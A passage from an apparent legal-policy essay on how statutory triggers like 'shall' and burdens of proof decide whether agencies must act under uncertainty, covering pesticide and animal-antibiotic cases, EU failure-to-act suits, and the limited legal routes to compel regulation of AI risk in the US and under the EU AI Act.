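Suppose 20 million people use a product. Scientists think there is a 5 percent chance that it injures 1 user in 10,000, and a 95 percent chance that it is harmless. If it is harmful, it injures 2,000 people, so the expected number of injuries is 5 percent of 2,000, which is 100, or 1 for every 200,000 users. The table assumes that each trigger comes with the word "shall".

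| Trigger | What the agency may do | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Proven harm | Study the product, but not restrict it, because it is probably harmless | Nothing yet. If research confirms the injuries, it must regulate |
| Reasonable anticipation of danger | Find a danger or find none, with reasons. Finding one is easier to defend if the injury is death than if it is a rash | Base its answer to any petition on the evidence of danger, and regulate if it finds one |
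| Failure to show safety | Approve the product if it can explain why a 95 percent chance of harmlessness is enough, or approve a weaker version that passes | Refuse or withdraw approval if it cannot find the product safe |

The evidence is the same in every row, but doubt favors the product under the first trigger and counts against it under the third. Under the second, the agency can decide either way, and a court would probably uphold its decision if the agency explained it well.

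The legal trigger for regulation also affects who wants more research. A manufacturer benefits from ignorance when the law requires proof of harm, as does an agency that would rather not regulate. If the manufacturer must instead show that its product is safe, it has a good reason to pay for studies.

### Chlorpyrifos

Farmers have used the insecticide chlorpyrifos on dozens of crops since 1965. As of 2017, it was the most widely used conventional insecticide in the United States by weight. It is an organophosphate, one of a family of chemicals that scientists first developed as nerve agents.

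The food law bans food containing pesticide residue unless the EPA has set a "tolerance", the maximum amount of that pesticide allowed on that food. The ban is a statutory default, a rule that applies if the agency does nothing. The EPA may set a tolerance, or "leave in effect" an existing one, only if it determines that the tolerance is safe. Since the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, "safe" has meant "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from all exposures to the pesticide combined, including drinking water. The EPA "shall modify or revoke" a tolerance that is not safe. The 1996 Act also largely stopped the agency from weighing safety against economic benefits.

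For years the EPA based its chlorpyrifos tolerances on one effect, the suppression of an enzyme that nerves need. In September 2007 two environmental groups petitioned for a ban, citing evidence of a second danger at lower doses. Rats and mice exposed in the womb had shown marked declines in thinking and movement. The Columbia Study was following pregnant women and their children, and over time it linked higher exposure before birth to lower IQ at age seven and tremors at age eleven.

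The human studies were fairly small, nobody knew how chlorpyrifos caused the damage, and other insecticides might have contributed. The EPA's scientific advisers still concluded in 2008, and again in 2012, that chlorpyrifos had probably played a part.

In November 2015 the EPA proposed to revoke every tolerance because it could not find them safe. Its advisers then rejected the method it had used to calculate a new safe level from umbilical cord blood. The agency changed its method and estimated that one- and two-year-olds' exposure from food alone was 140 times the level of concern.

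In April 2017, under a new administration, the EPA denied the petition. It said the science on brain development "remains unresolved" and that it would keep studying the question during a routine review that might last until 2022.

With this answer, the agency came close to admitting that the tolerances were unlawful under the food law, because an agency that considers the question of harm unresolved can hardly be reasonably certain that there is none. The answer would have been defensible under a law that required proof of harm.

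The Ninth Circuit's *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (2021) adopted essentially that reasoning. Judge Jed Rakoff wrote that the EPA's denial of the petition had left in effect tolerances that the agency admitted it had not found safe. The EPA argued that the petitioners had supplied too little evidence to require it to reopen the matter. Rakoff answered that once the agency learns of "genuine questions" about a tolerance, from a petition or otherwise, it has its own duty to decide whether the tolerance is still safe. He gave the EPA 60 days from the date the ruling took effect to revoke the tolerances or change them to levels it could find safe.

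Judge Jay Bybee dissented because he thought the majority had put the burden of persuasion on the wrong side and had overruled the EPA on technical evidence within its expertise. Rakoff has the better argument about the burden, because the words "leave in effect" are in the statute. But Bybee had some reason to worry, because if a petitioner only has to raise a question, the EPA might have to repeat its safety finding for a pesticide whenever a new study appears. Rakoff's only safeguard is that the question must be "genuine", a word he had little need to define because the EPA's own scientists had raised the questions.

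Bybee also warned, correctly, that the 60-day limit would probably decide the outcome in advance. The EPA revoked all the tolerances in 2021. Farm groups sued in a different circuit, and on November 2, 2023, the Eighth Circuit threw out the ban as arbitrary and capricious in *Red River Valley Sugarbeet Growers Association v. Regan*. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Red River Valley Sugarbeet Growers Association v. Regan*, the EPA had considered keeping some uses especially valuable to farmers. The judges held that the agency had acted as though it had no choice, when it could have kept those that met the safety standard and banned the rest.

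The reasoning in the two rulings is easier to reconcile than the results. The Eighth Circuit faulted the EPA for revoking tolerances that might have met the safety standard, but it did not accept unresolved science as a reason to keep a tolerance. Because the court struck down the whole ban, however, it also restored the tolerances that the EPA had been ready to end, without any new finding that they were safe. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Eighth Circuit Ruling Revives Foods Uses for Chlorpyrifos* describes the effect as reinstating the pesticide's use on food crops.

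In December 2024 the EPA proposed to keep chlorpyrifos tolerances for eleven crops, including apples, soybeans and sugar beets, and to revoke the others. Neither court identified a safe amount, and in 2026, 19 years after the petition, whether chlorpyrifos is legal on a particular food still depends on what the EPA can find about that use.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

A law can require that a product be shown to be safe and still leave an agency free to do nothing. A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug for animals. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the agency "shall" withdraw that approval if it "finds" that, in light of new evidence, the drug "is not shown to be safe".

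Since the 1950s, farmers have put low doses of antibiotics in feed to make healthy animals grow faster. Bacteria in the animals can become resistant to the drugs and then spread to people. In 1977 the FDA announced that manufacturers had not resolved basic safety questions about using penicillin in this way. It reached a similar conclusion about most such uses of tetracyclines, another family of antibiotics, and offered the companies hearings on both.

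The FDA never held the hearings on antibiotics in animal feed that it had offered in its 1977 notices. Committees in Congress told the agency to wait for more research, and in 1983 it put the matter on hold, though it said its concerns had not lessened. Public-interest groups petitioned in 1999 and 2005, then sued in 2011. In response, the FDA denied the petitions and withdrew the notices, preferring to ask the drug companies to cut back voluntarily.

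A trial judge ordered the FDA to hold hearings on withdrawing approval, but the Second Circuit reversed the order two to one in *NRDC v. US FDA* (2014). The groups that sued argued that the FDA had already made a finding, which obliged it to hold a hearing, make a second finding and withdraw approval. The FDA argued that only a finding made after a hearing obliges it to act.

Judge Gerard Lynch admitted that the sentence was ambiguous but thought the FDA's reading more natural. He reasoned that the statute mentions only one finding and agencies usually make findings at the end of a hearing, so the FDA was free not to start one. He distinguished *Massachusetts* because the Clean Air Act had confined the EPA to a scientific question, whereas nothing in the drug law limited the FDA's reasons for not holding a hearing. The agency could consider the cost of a long proceeding and its preference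 for cooperation.

Chief Judge Robert Katzmann objected in dissent that the FDA could now openly declare an animal drug unsafe and still refuse to withdraw its approval. One of his best arguments, according to Legal Planet's *FDA Discretion and Animal Antibiotics* (2014), is that the agency could not lawfully approve these uses of antibiotics if a company applied for them today. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Antibiotics in Animal Feed and Thin Statutory Interpretation* (2014) argues that the ruling "sanctions egregious agency delay".

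Lynch's reading of the sentence is defensible, but it makes the safety test strict for new drugs and almost optional for old ones. The pesticide law avoids this problem because the EPA must find a tolerance safe even to leave it in place. Under the animal drug law, the FDA's duty arises only after a procedure that the FDA can decline to begin.

### Whether precaution is coherent

Cass Sunstein, who defended agencies that say "not now", is also the best-known critic of precaution as a general principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he attacks the strong form of the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a possible harm even when the evidence is uncertain. (The European Union's treaties refer to the principle without defining it.) He argues that the strong form is incoherent because regulation carries risks too, so a rule against any step that might cause serious harm would forbid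 both regulating and not regulating. For example, slow approval of medicines protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without a cure, and a ban on one pesticide may lead farmers to use a worse one.

Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle gives guidance because they notice only some of the risks. New dangers are vivid, and losses feel worse than missed gains of the same size.

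To illustrate his point, suppose the invented product also prevents 300 injuries among its 20 million users. Taking it off the market would avoid an expected 100 injuries but allow 300 others. If the law ignores benefits, an agency that cannot find the product safe must still remove it.

Congress has sometimes accounted for the risk that regulating one hazard will create another. Before the EPA could prohibit a fuel additive under section 211, it had to find that the likely replacement would not be as dangerous or more so. The pesticide law allows less of this balancing. The EPA may consider a serious disruption of the food supply only under a narrow exception for harms, such as cancer, that may have no safe threshold.

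Defenders of precaution answer that the harm from waiting is often harder to undo than the harm from acting. An agency that bans a pesticide too early can lift the ban later, but it cannot restore the IQ points a child has lost. Acting early keeps both choices open while research continues, and economists treat that flexibility as valuable. Sunstein accepts a good deal of this argument but points out that regulation can also do permanent damage, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason for precaution only when waiting would do the less reversible harm.

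A second defense concerns catastrophes. Expected injuries are easy to calculate for the invented product because the example includes the probabilities, but the probabilities of an unprecedented disaster may be unknown. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad when there are no reliable probabilities, people have little to gain by gambling, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Sunstein himself has proposed a similar principle for catastrophes. Gardiner's conditions prevent the argument from justifying a ban on everything, but they also exclude most of what agencies regulate. The argument also doesn't help if regulating might itself lead to a catastrophe.

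The reply closest to American law is that precaution is a rule about the burden of proof. Noah Sachs, a law professor, argued in 2011 that critics mistake such a rule for a command to avoid all risk. In his view, the company that profits from a product should have to show that the product's risks are acceptable, partly because the company is well placed to do the testing. Such a rule is never paralyzing, because the default is to withhold approval until the evidence is good enough. The ban on pesticide residues without a tolerance works this way.

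Sachs refutes the charge of incoherence, at least for statutes that specify what someone must show and what happens if they fail. But Sunstein's more practical complaint remains, because a coherent rule can still prevent 100 injuries while causing 300 others. This problem is more serious when people lose more while waiting for the evidence. Farmers who have a safer substitute for a pesticide may lose very little, but patients who have no other treatment may die.

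## Whether present law could compel action on AI risk

Congress has not given any federal agency a general duty to protect the public from artificial intelligence. People who want to force an agency to act on AI therefore have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other things, such as cars, medical devices and dishonest advertising. A statute's usefulness to them depends on whether the conditions that trigger agency action cover AI, whether it uses the mandatory word "shall", and whether anyone can sue if the agency does nothing.

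Section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the basis for the fluoride petition, lets a judge weigh the evidence afresh. That would make it the best tool in American law for compelling action on AI risk, but it covers only chemicals. Five other statutes are more plausible.

### Five American statutes

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices, including those that involve chatbots. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) needn't wait for proof of harm. But the Act provides only that the FTC "may" make rules about such practices. Before proposing one, the FTC must also have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, which is easier to show for a common sales trick than for a danger that only one or two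 companies' models might pose. Private persons can't sue under the Act, but they can petition for a rule and challenge a refusal.

The Consumer Product Safety Act covers any "article" that people use in homes, schools or recreation. An AI toy is clearly an article, but a chatbot in a web browser may not be. The Consumer Product Safety Commission "may" set a standard when one is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury. It must rely on the industry's voluntary standard instead if that would reduce the risk enough.

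This law used to be much stronger. Under the original 1972 Act, if the Commission denied a petition or left it unanswered for 120 days, the petitioner could sue in a trial court. If the petitioner proved that the product presented an unreasonable risk and that the Commission's inaction exposed consumers to it, the judge had to order the Commission to start making a rule. Congress repealed that provision in 1981. The Commission now has to answer petitions within a reasonable time and give reasons.

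The medical-device provisions of the food and drug law have the strictest trigger of the five. The FDA "shall" deny approval to a device in the highest-risk class if its maker has not shown a reasonable assurance of safety. A new type of device falls into that class automatically unless the FDA moves it to a lower one, so by default the law bars the maker from selling it. Doubt about an AI system that diagnoses cancer in a new way therefore counts against the product.

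However, a product is a device only if its maker intends it for medical use. The law usually doesn't cover a company that sells a general chatbot and makes no medical claims, even if many of its users ask about chest pain. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. And if a company sells an AI device without permission, outsiders can't make the FDA stop it. The statute reserves enforcement for the federal government, and after *Heckler v. Chaney* courts won't normally review the FDA's refusal to enforce it.

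The vehicle safety law, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration administers, covers software that drives a car or helps drive it. In 2023, for instance, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over its Autopilot system. Any interested person can petition for a new safety standard or for a finding that a particular vehicle has a defect, and the agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days.

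The Defense Production Act lets the President direct industrial production for national defense and collect information from companies. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their training and their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. No one could have used the Act to stop him, because it gives the President powers without requiring him to use them. The Supreme Court has held that the President is not an "agency" under the APA, and the Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the part of the APA that contains the right to petition.

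| Statute | Does its trigger reach AI? | Does it say "shall"? | Can someone sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes, where a business practice is unfair or deceptive | No, the FTC "may" make rules | Only over how the FTC handles a petition |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | Yes for physical products, doubtful for software alone | No, the Commission "may" set standards | Only over how the Commission handles a petition |
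| Medical-device provisions | Only if the maker intends a medical use | Yes for denying approval, no for enforcement | Sometimes over an approval, generally not over a failure to enforce |
| Vehicle safety law | Yes for software that drives or helps to drive | Yes for answering petitions within 120 days, and for ordering a recall after finding a defect | Yes over a late answer or a refusal to set a standard, generally not over a refusal to investigate a defect |
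| Defense Production Act | Yes, where national defense is involved | No | Almost never |

All of these statutes except the FTC Act and the Defense Production Act apply to AI only in particular products. None of the five requires an agency to decide whether a general-purpose AI model is dangerous.

### A petition about driverless cars

The vehicle safety law offers the strongest route, because it combines a real deadline with a refusal that a court can review. Suppose that people in a city with driverless taxis want a federal standard requiring the software to recognize an ambulance and get out of its way. They would proceed like this:

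1. They petition the agency, setting out the facts that they think make a standard necessary and briefly describing what it should contain.
2. The agency has 120 days to grant or deny the petition.
3. If it misses the date, they sue under section 706(1) of the APA. Answering the petition is a discrete act that the law requires, so the claim fits *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*. A judge in Washington, D.C., would still probably weigh the agency's other work before setting a new date.
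4. If the agency grants the petition, it must begin a proceeding promptly, and the lead-dust case suggests that it can't then let the proceeding drift for years.
5. If the agency denies the petition, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, and a court can review them.

The last step, court review of the agency's refusal, is the hardest for the petitioners. The Supreme Court called such review "extremely limited" in *Massachusetts v. EPA* and has shown no interest in changing that standard. According to Fed Circuit Blog's *McKinney v. Collins*, a petitioner asked the Court to overrule this part of the decision, arguing that it prevented "any meaningful inquiry" into a denial. The Court declined to hear the case on June 1, 2026.

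The agency would also have a good scientific excuse. The law requires each vehicle standard to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms", which means roughly that a test should give the same result whoever runs it. Such a test is fairly easy to write for a brake pedal but much harder for software that has learned from millions of examples and may handle one ambulance correctly and the next badly. The agency could say it has no sound way to choose a test, much as the EPA said it could not choose a number for acid rain. A court would probably accept this if the agency identified what was missing, but it should not accept a bare statement that the technology is changing fast.

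A defect petition has the advantage of dealing with cars already on the road. Once the agency decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it "shall" order the manufacturer to notify the owners and fix the problem. But the D.C. Circuit held in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), a case about Ford cars, that courts cannot review the agency's refusal to reopen a defect investigation. The judges treated the refusal as a decision not to enforce, like the FDA's in *Chaney*. Petitioners are entitled to an answer and published reasons, but in that court they probably can't challenge the reasons, however poor.

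Petitioners would also need standing. Someone who crosses the street in front of driverless taxis every day has a stronger claim to standing than someone worried about AI in general. Savitz, in *Adjudication Hiding in Plain Sight*, argues that courts are wrong to apply the usual standing rules to people challenging an agency's response to their own petition, but courts still apply them.

### What happened when people asked

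The clearest American refusal so far concerned political deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings). Federal election law forbids a candidate from falsely claiming to speak or act for another candidate in a way that damages the other candidate. Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to make a rule applying this ban to deliberately deceptive AI content.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators' Scrutiny* reports that the FEC's commissioners deadlocked along party lines over whether to take public comments on Public Citizen's first petition. Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, argued that the FEC had no power over deepfakes and that Public Citizen should go to Congress. Public Citizen petitioned again on July 13, 2023, and this time the FEC took comments and received more than 2,000.

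The Federal Election Commission (FEC) voted on September 19, 2024, not to open a rulemaking on AI in campaign ads (*Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Its formal notice, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), gives two reasons and does not mention scientific uncertainty. The FEC said that opening a rulemaking was within its discretion, and that the statute is "technology neutral" and already covers fraud committed with AI, so it would deal with AI case by case.

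Instead of a binding rule, the FEC issued an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads the law. *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* called this an important bipartisan step that brought clarity before the 2024 election. The rule brought less clarity than the commissioners suggest. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* points out that the rule does not bind campaigns or specify whether a fake video of a candidate's words or actions counts as fraudulent misrepresentation. Public Citizen mainly wanted an answer to that second question. A candidate who publishes a fake video of a rival might argue that he was only talking about the rival, not claiming to speak for him.

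The refusal would probably still have survived in court. The election law bans certain conduct but doesn't require the FEC to judge whether deepfakes are dangerous, so the FEC, unlike the EPA in *Massachusetts*, was not avoiding a judgment required by statute.

Election law offers another way into court. Anyone can file a complaint with the FEC about a particular advertisement, and if the FEC dismisses it or does nothing for 120 days, the complainant can sue the FEC. If the FEC then ignores a ruling against it, the complainant can sue the campaign directly. Congress rarely gives private parties this much power over enforcement, although judges on the D.C. Circuit have disagreed about when commissioners can defeat such a suit by citing prosecutorial discretion.

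The FTC has made its position on AI rules clear without waiting for a petition. On January 27, 2026, Chris Mufarrige, who runs its Bureau of Consumer Protection, told a privacy conference that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking (Coyer, 2026, *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*). The previous month, the FTC had set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that allegedly helped people write fake product reviews. It cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs agencies to roll back rules and decisions that hinder AI innovation. National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that the FTC will rely more on selective enforcement of existing law.

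Nobody can sue over a remark at a conference, but if someone petitioned the FTC for an AI rule, the agency would have to answer formally. "No appetite" would be a very poor answer, because the FTC would need a reason that fits the statute, such as a lack of evidence that a practice is widespread. It could probably find one easily, since the FTC Act says only that it "may" make rules.

New federal duties are unlikely to come from the White House either. On March 20, 2026, it published a policy framework that recommended that Congress act but rejected a new federal rulemaking body for AI, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

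### What an American court could order

Today a federal court could order an agency to answer a petition about AI. It could also throw out a badly reasoned refusal and tell the agency to explain its decision properly. If the agency still gave no lawful reason, a judge might order it to begin making a rule, as Judge Gasch did in the horse-soring case. And if the FDA approved an AI device without the required showing of safety, a court could set the approval aside, provided the plaintiff had standing.

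A court could not order any agency to test, license or limit general-purpose AI models, because none of these statutes requires an agency to do so. Better evidence of danger wouldn't change this. Even if scientists agreed that a particular model was extremely dangerous, the FTC would still have a power it "may" use, and the President would still be free not to use the Defense Production Act.

### Precaution in European law

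The European Union starts from a more cautious position. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) bases environmental policy on the precautionary principle, and EU courts have also applied the principle to health.

A case about antibiotics in animal feed shows how the principle works. In 1998, when the FDA had still not acted on its 1977 notices, the EU's governments banned several of these drugs. Pfizer, which made one of them, sued and pointed out that the EU's own scientific committee had not found an immediate risk. The court now called the General Court upheld the ban in Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002). It held that the EU may act before science has fully demonstrated a risk, but not on a purely hypothetical one.

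So the principle protected a regulator that had decided to act, but it is much less useful for challenging a decision to wait, because it doesn't specify what the EU must do or by when. To compel action, a challenger needs a law that imposes a specific duty.

### The action for failure to act

Article 265 TFEU lets the EU's courts rule that an institution has unlawfully failed to act. The usual target is the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and fills in many of their details. A case goes as follows:

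1. The challenger formally calls on the institution to act.
2. The institution has two months to "define its position". If it adopts the measure or clearly refuses, the action for failure to act ends, and the challenger may have to attack the refusal in a different kind of case.
3. If the institution does neither, the challenger has another two months to sue.
4. If the challenger wins, the court declares that the institution broke the law. Article 266 then requires the institution to do what is necessary to comply.

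The court doesn't write the measure or set a date for it. It can fine a member state that ignores a judgment, but not the Commission. In that respect, the remedy is weaker than an American court order that sets a deadline.

### Sweden v Commission

The leading example concerns endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. In 2012 the EU adopted a law on biocides, products such as disinfectants and rat poison. The law generally barred active substances that disrupt hormones. Regulators needed scientific criteria for identifying these substances, and the law provided that the Commission "shall adopt" the criteria by December 13, 2013.

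The Commission published draft criteria. In the summer of 2013 critics attacked the draft as scientifically unfounded and warned that it would disrupt trade within the EU. The Commission then missed the deadline. The Council of the European Union's *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), a note by the Council's lawyers, recounts that in February 2014 the Commission told Sweden it planned to assess the economic and other effects and consult the public. When Sweden formally called on the Commission to act, it replied in May that this work was still going on. The General Court later held that this reply did not define the Commission's position, so Sweden could sue.

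Sweden did so in July 2014. France, Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland, the European Parliament and the Council all joined on its side, and on December 16, 2015, it won. In its press release, the General Court of the European Union's *By failing to adopt measures concerning the specification of scientific criteria* (2015), the court described the duty as a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation". It rejected each of the Commission's excuses:

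- **The deadline was only a target.** The wording was perfectly clear. The legislature had not changed the date, and the Commission had never asked it to.
- **Critics said the draft criteria had no basis in science.** The criticism was irrelevant to whether the Commission had to act by the date.
- **The criteria would affect trade.** The legislature had already balanced trade against health and the environment, and the Commission could not reopen that balance.
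- **The Commission needed to assess the effects first.** The law required no such assessment, and even if it had, the deadline would still have applied.

The Food Packaging Forum reports that on the day of the judgment a Commission representative still defended the delay, saying that the criteria had to rest on "solid scientific grounds" and that the subject was highly complex. Both points may well be true. The judges did not dispute them, because the law set a deadline and neither point excused missing it.

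This is stricter than *Massachusetts*, which left room for an agency to plead profound uncertainty. It is closer to the American cases in which a court refused to excuse a missed deadline. But the judgment did not produce the criteria quickly. Roger (2017) suggested in *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars* that the court might need to intervene again. The Commission adopted the criteria for biocides in September 2017, 21 months after the judgment and almost four years late.

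### Dates in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets several deadlines for the Commission. The first important one is in Article 6(5), which provides that the Commission "shall" publish guidelines by February 2, 2026, on which AI systems count as high-risk, with practical examples. High-risk systems include many of those that companies and governments use in hiring, education, credit and policing, and they face the Act's strictest rules short of a ban. Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* reports that the Commission missed this deadline, and CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* reports that it then missed a second one it had set itself.

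Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission released the draft on May 19, 2026. The compliance firm Secure Privacy (2026) expects the final version by the end of the year. The draft doesn't excuse the Commission, which had also published draft criteria for endocrine disruptors before Sweden sued.

European standards bodies had longer delays. They missed an April 2025 deadline for writing technical standards for high-risk systems, then missed a later one in August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and are still working on the rest (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Nobody can use Article 265 against these bodies because they are not EU institutions.

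The EU dealt with the delays by changing the law. The Commission proposed amendments on November 19, 2025, according to the law firm Cooley, which led to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The regulation attributes both postponements to missing standards and guidance and the slow creation of national regulators.

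In *Sweden v Commission* the judges noted that the Commission had never asked for more time. With the AI Act it did ask for a delay and got one, but mainly for companies. The Commission's own lateness was a reason for postponing others' obligations. The amendments expressly exclude Article 6(5) from the postponement, so the Commission's deadline of February 2, 2026, still stands and the Commission is still in breach.

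The amendments also gave the Commission new tasks:

| Commission task | Date | Would it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | February 2, 2026 (missed) | No |
| Guidelines on combining AI Act duties with product-safety duties | August 1, 2027 | No |
| Rules relaxing AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection | August 2, 2027 | Yes |
| Guidance and a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale | September 2, 2027 | No |
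| AI safety requirements for machinery | Must apply by August 2, 2028 | Yes |

Someone seeking protection would have the best case over the machinery task. Like the endocrine criteria, it is a binding measure that the Commission "shall adopt" in time for a fixed date. The other binding measure would mostly relax companies' duties, so a manufacturer is more likely than a safety group to complain if it comes late. The monitoring template was also a binding measure, due in February 2026, until the amendments turned it into guidance and gave the Commission another 19 months.

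### Powers over general-purpose models

The tasks in the table concern particular uses of AI. But the dangers that worry many safety researchers come from general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and the AI Act treats these models quite differently.

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act itself has required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The 2026 amendments did not postpone these duties. Companies therefore have obligations without anyone having to force the Commission to write a rule first, which is a large advantage over American law.

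Enforcement, however, is optional. The Commission "may" ask a developer for documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. It gained these powers in August 2026, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while civil society groups press for full enforcement. But a court could not require it to ask such questions, because none of these powers carries an unconditional obligation of the kind Sweden relied on.

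Two duties come closer to compelling action. The Commission must review each year whether to extend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, so it has to make a judgment, but it need not act on it. It also "shall" update the thresholds that identify the most powerful models "when necessary" to keep up with the technology, which resembles "from time to time" in the Clean Air Act. The Commission can reply that an update isn't necessary yet, and a court would find it hard to call such a duty unconditional.

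The amendments created a similar rule for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these systems, "may" open an investigation. If it finds that a company has broken the rules, it "shall" adopt a decision establishing this. As with animal drugs in the United States, the regulator has a duty to act only after it makes a finding, and it is free not to investigate.

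One new duty requires the AI Office to answer national regulators. A regulator with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why not. The Office could still lawfully refuse, but it would have to do so in writing to another public authority.

### Why private parties struggle to sue

Sweden could sue simply because it was a member state. Under Article 265, a private person or company may complain only that an institution failed to address to them an act "other than a recommendation or an opinion". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads this as also covering failure to adopt an act that would have concerned them directly and individually.

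The main obstacle is the requirement that a plaintiff be "individually" concerned. Under Plaumann v Commission (1963), a plaintiff must be affected because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. A German importer of clementines had challenged a decision about import duties, and the Court held that he was not individually concerned because anyone could import clementines.

People who fear a widespread danger almost never pass this test. In Carvalho v Parliament and Council (2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak and that drought, heat and flooding were already harming them. The Court dismissed their case because climate change affects everyone, and did not decide whether the targets were adequate. An ordinary user worried about an AI model would be in a worse position, since the families could at least point to damage to their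 farms. Massachusetts, however, won standing in 2007 on much the same facts about climate change.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems are not binding, so a private party probably can't sue over the Commission's failure to issue them. A member state has a much better chance, because the treaty doesn't exclude non-binding acts when a government sues.

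The alternatives are weak. Environmental groups can ask EU institutions to review an omission that breaks environmental law, then challenge the answer in court, but groups concerned with AI have no such right. National courts can ask the Court of Justice whether an EU measure is valid, but not whether an institution has failed to adopt one. A private person can complain to a national regulator about an AI system and hope the regulator uses its right to a reply from the AI Office, or try to persuade a government to sue.

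### What a European court could declare

The EU's courts could act today on one AI matter, the Commission's overdue guidelines on high-risk systems. A member state, the Parliament or the Council would have to bring the case. If the case succeeded, the court would declare that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission would then have to publish the guidelines, but it could decide their content. It would have very little defense on the merits, because the deadline is clear and the legislature chose not to move it.

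Such a suit would have little practical value. If a government called on the Commission in December 2026 to act, it could not sue before February 2027. Sweden's case took 17 months from filing to judgment, even though the court gave it priority. At that pace, a ruling would come in mid-2028, long after the final guidelines are due and after many of the high-risk rules have taken effect. A government would gain more by preparing to sue if the Commission has not adopted the machinery requirements by August 2028.

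For general-purpose models, no court could currently order the Commission to investigate, restrict or withdraw anything. The companies have binding duties and the Commission has strong powers, but the Commission decides whether to use those powers.

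## How a statute could compel action on AI risk

Congress could give an agency the kind of duty over AI that current law lacks. Several members have drafted bills that would partly do this, but none has become law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the bills matter mainly as drafts for the next Congress to borrow from. They differ most in what would happen if the responsible agency did nothing.

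### Three bills

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers the most powerful "frontier" models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees that day as the latest action. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that a month later one of the bill's sponsors was pushing for a September committee vote and new language on containing models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

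The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) shows no action on the bill after it was referred to the Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it.

The third bill, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is much more drastic. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has written rules.

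| Bill | What must the agency do? | What happens if it does nothing? | Does the bill let the public sue the agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Issue three sets of rules within 180 days | Developers must still publish safety plans, but outside verification never starts | No, so plaintiffs would rely on the APA |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Set up a testing program within 90 days | Unclear, but possibly no one may release an advanced model | No, so plaintiffs would rely on the APA |
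| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Write safety rules and a process for reviewing models | Advanced development stays paused | The sponsors' summary lists no such right |

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but these mainly bind developers. Companies must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A resident who thinks a model is dangerous can't use these reporting duties to make a state agency decide whether it is.

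### What the FRONTIER Act would compel

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

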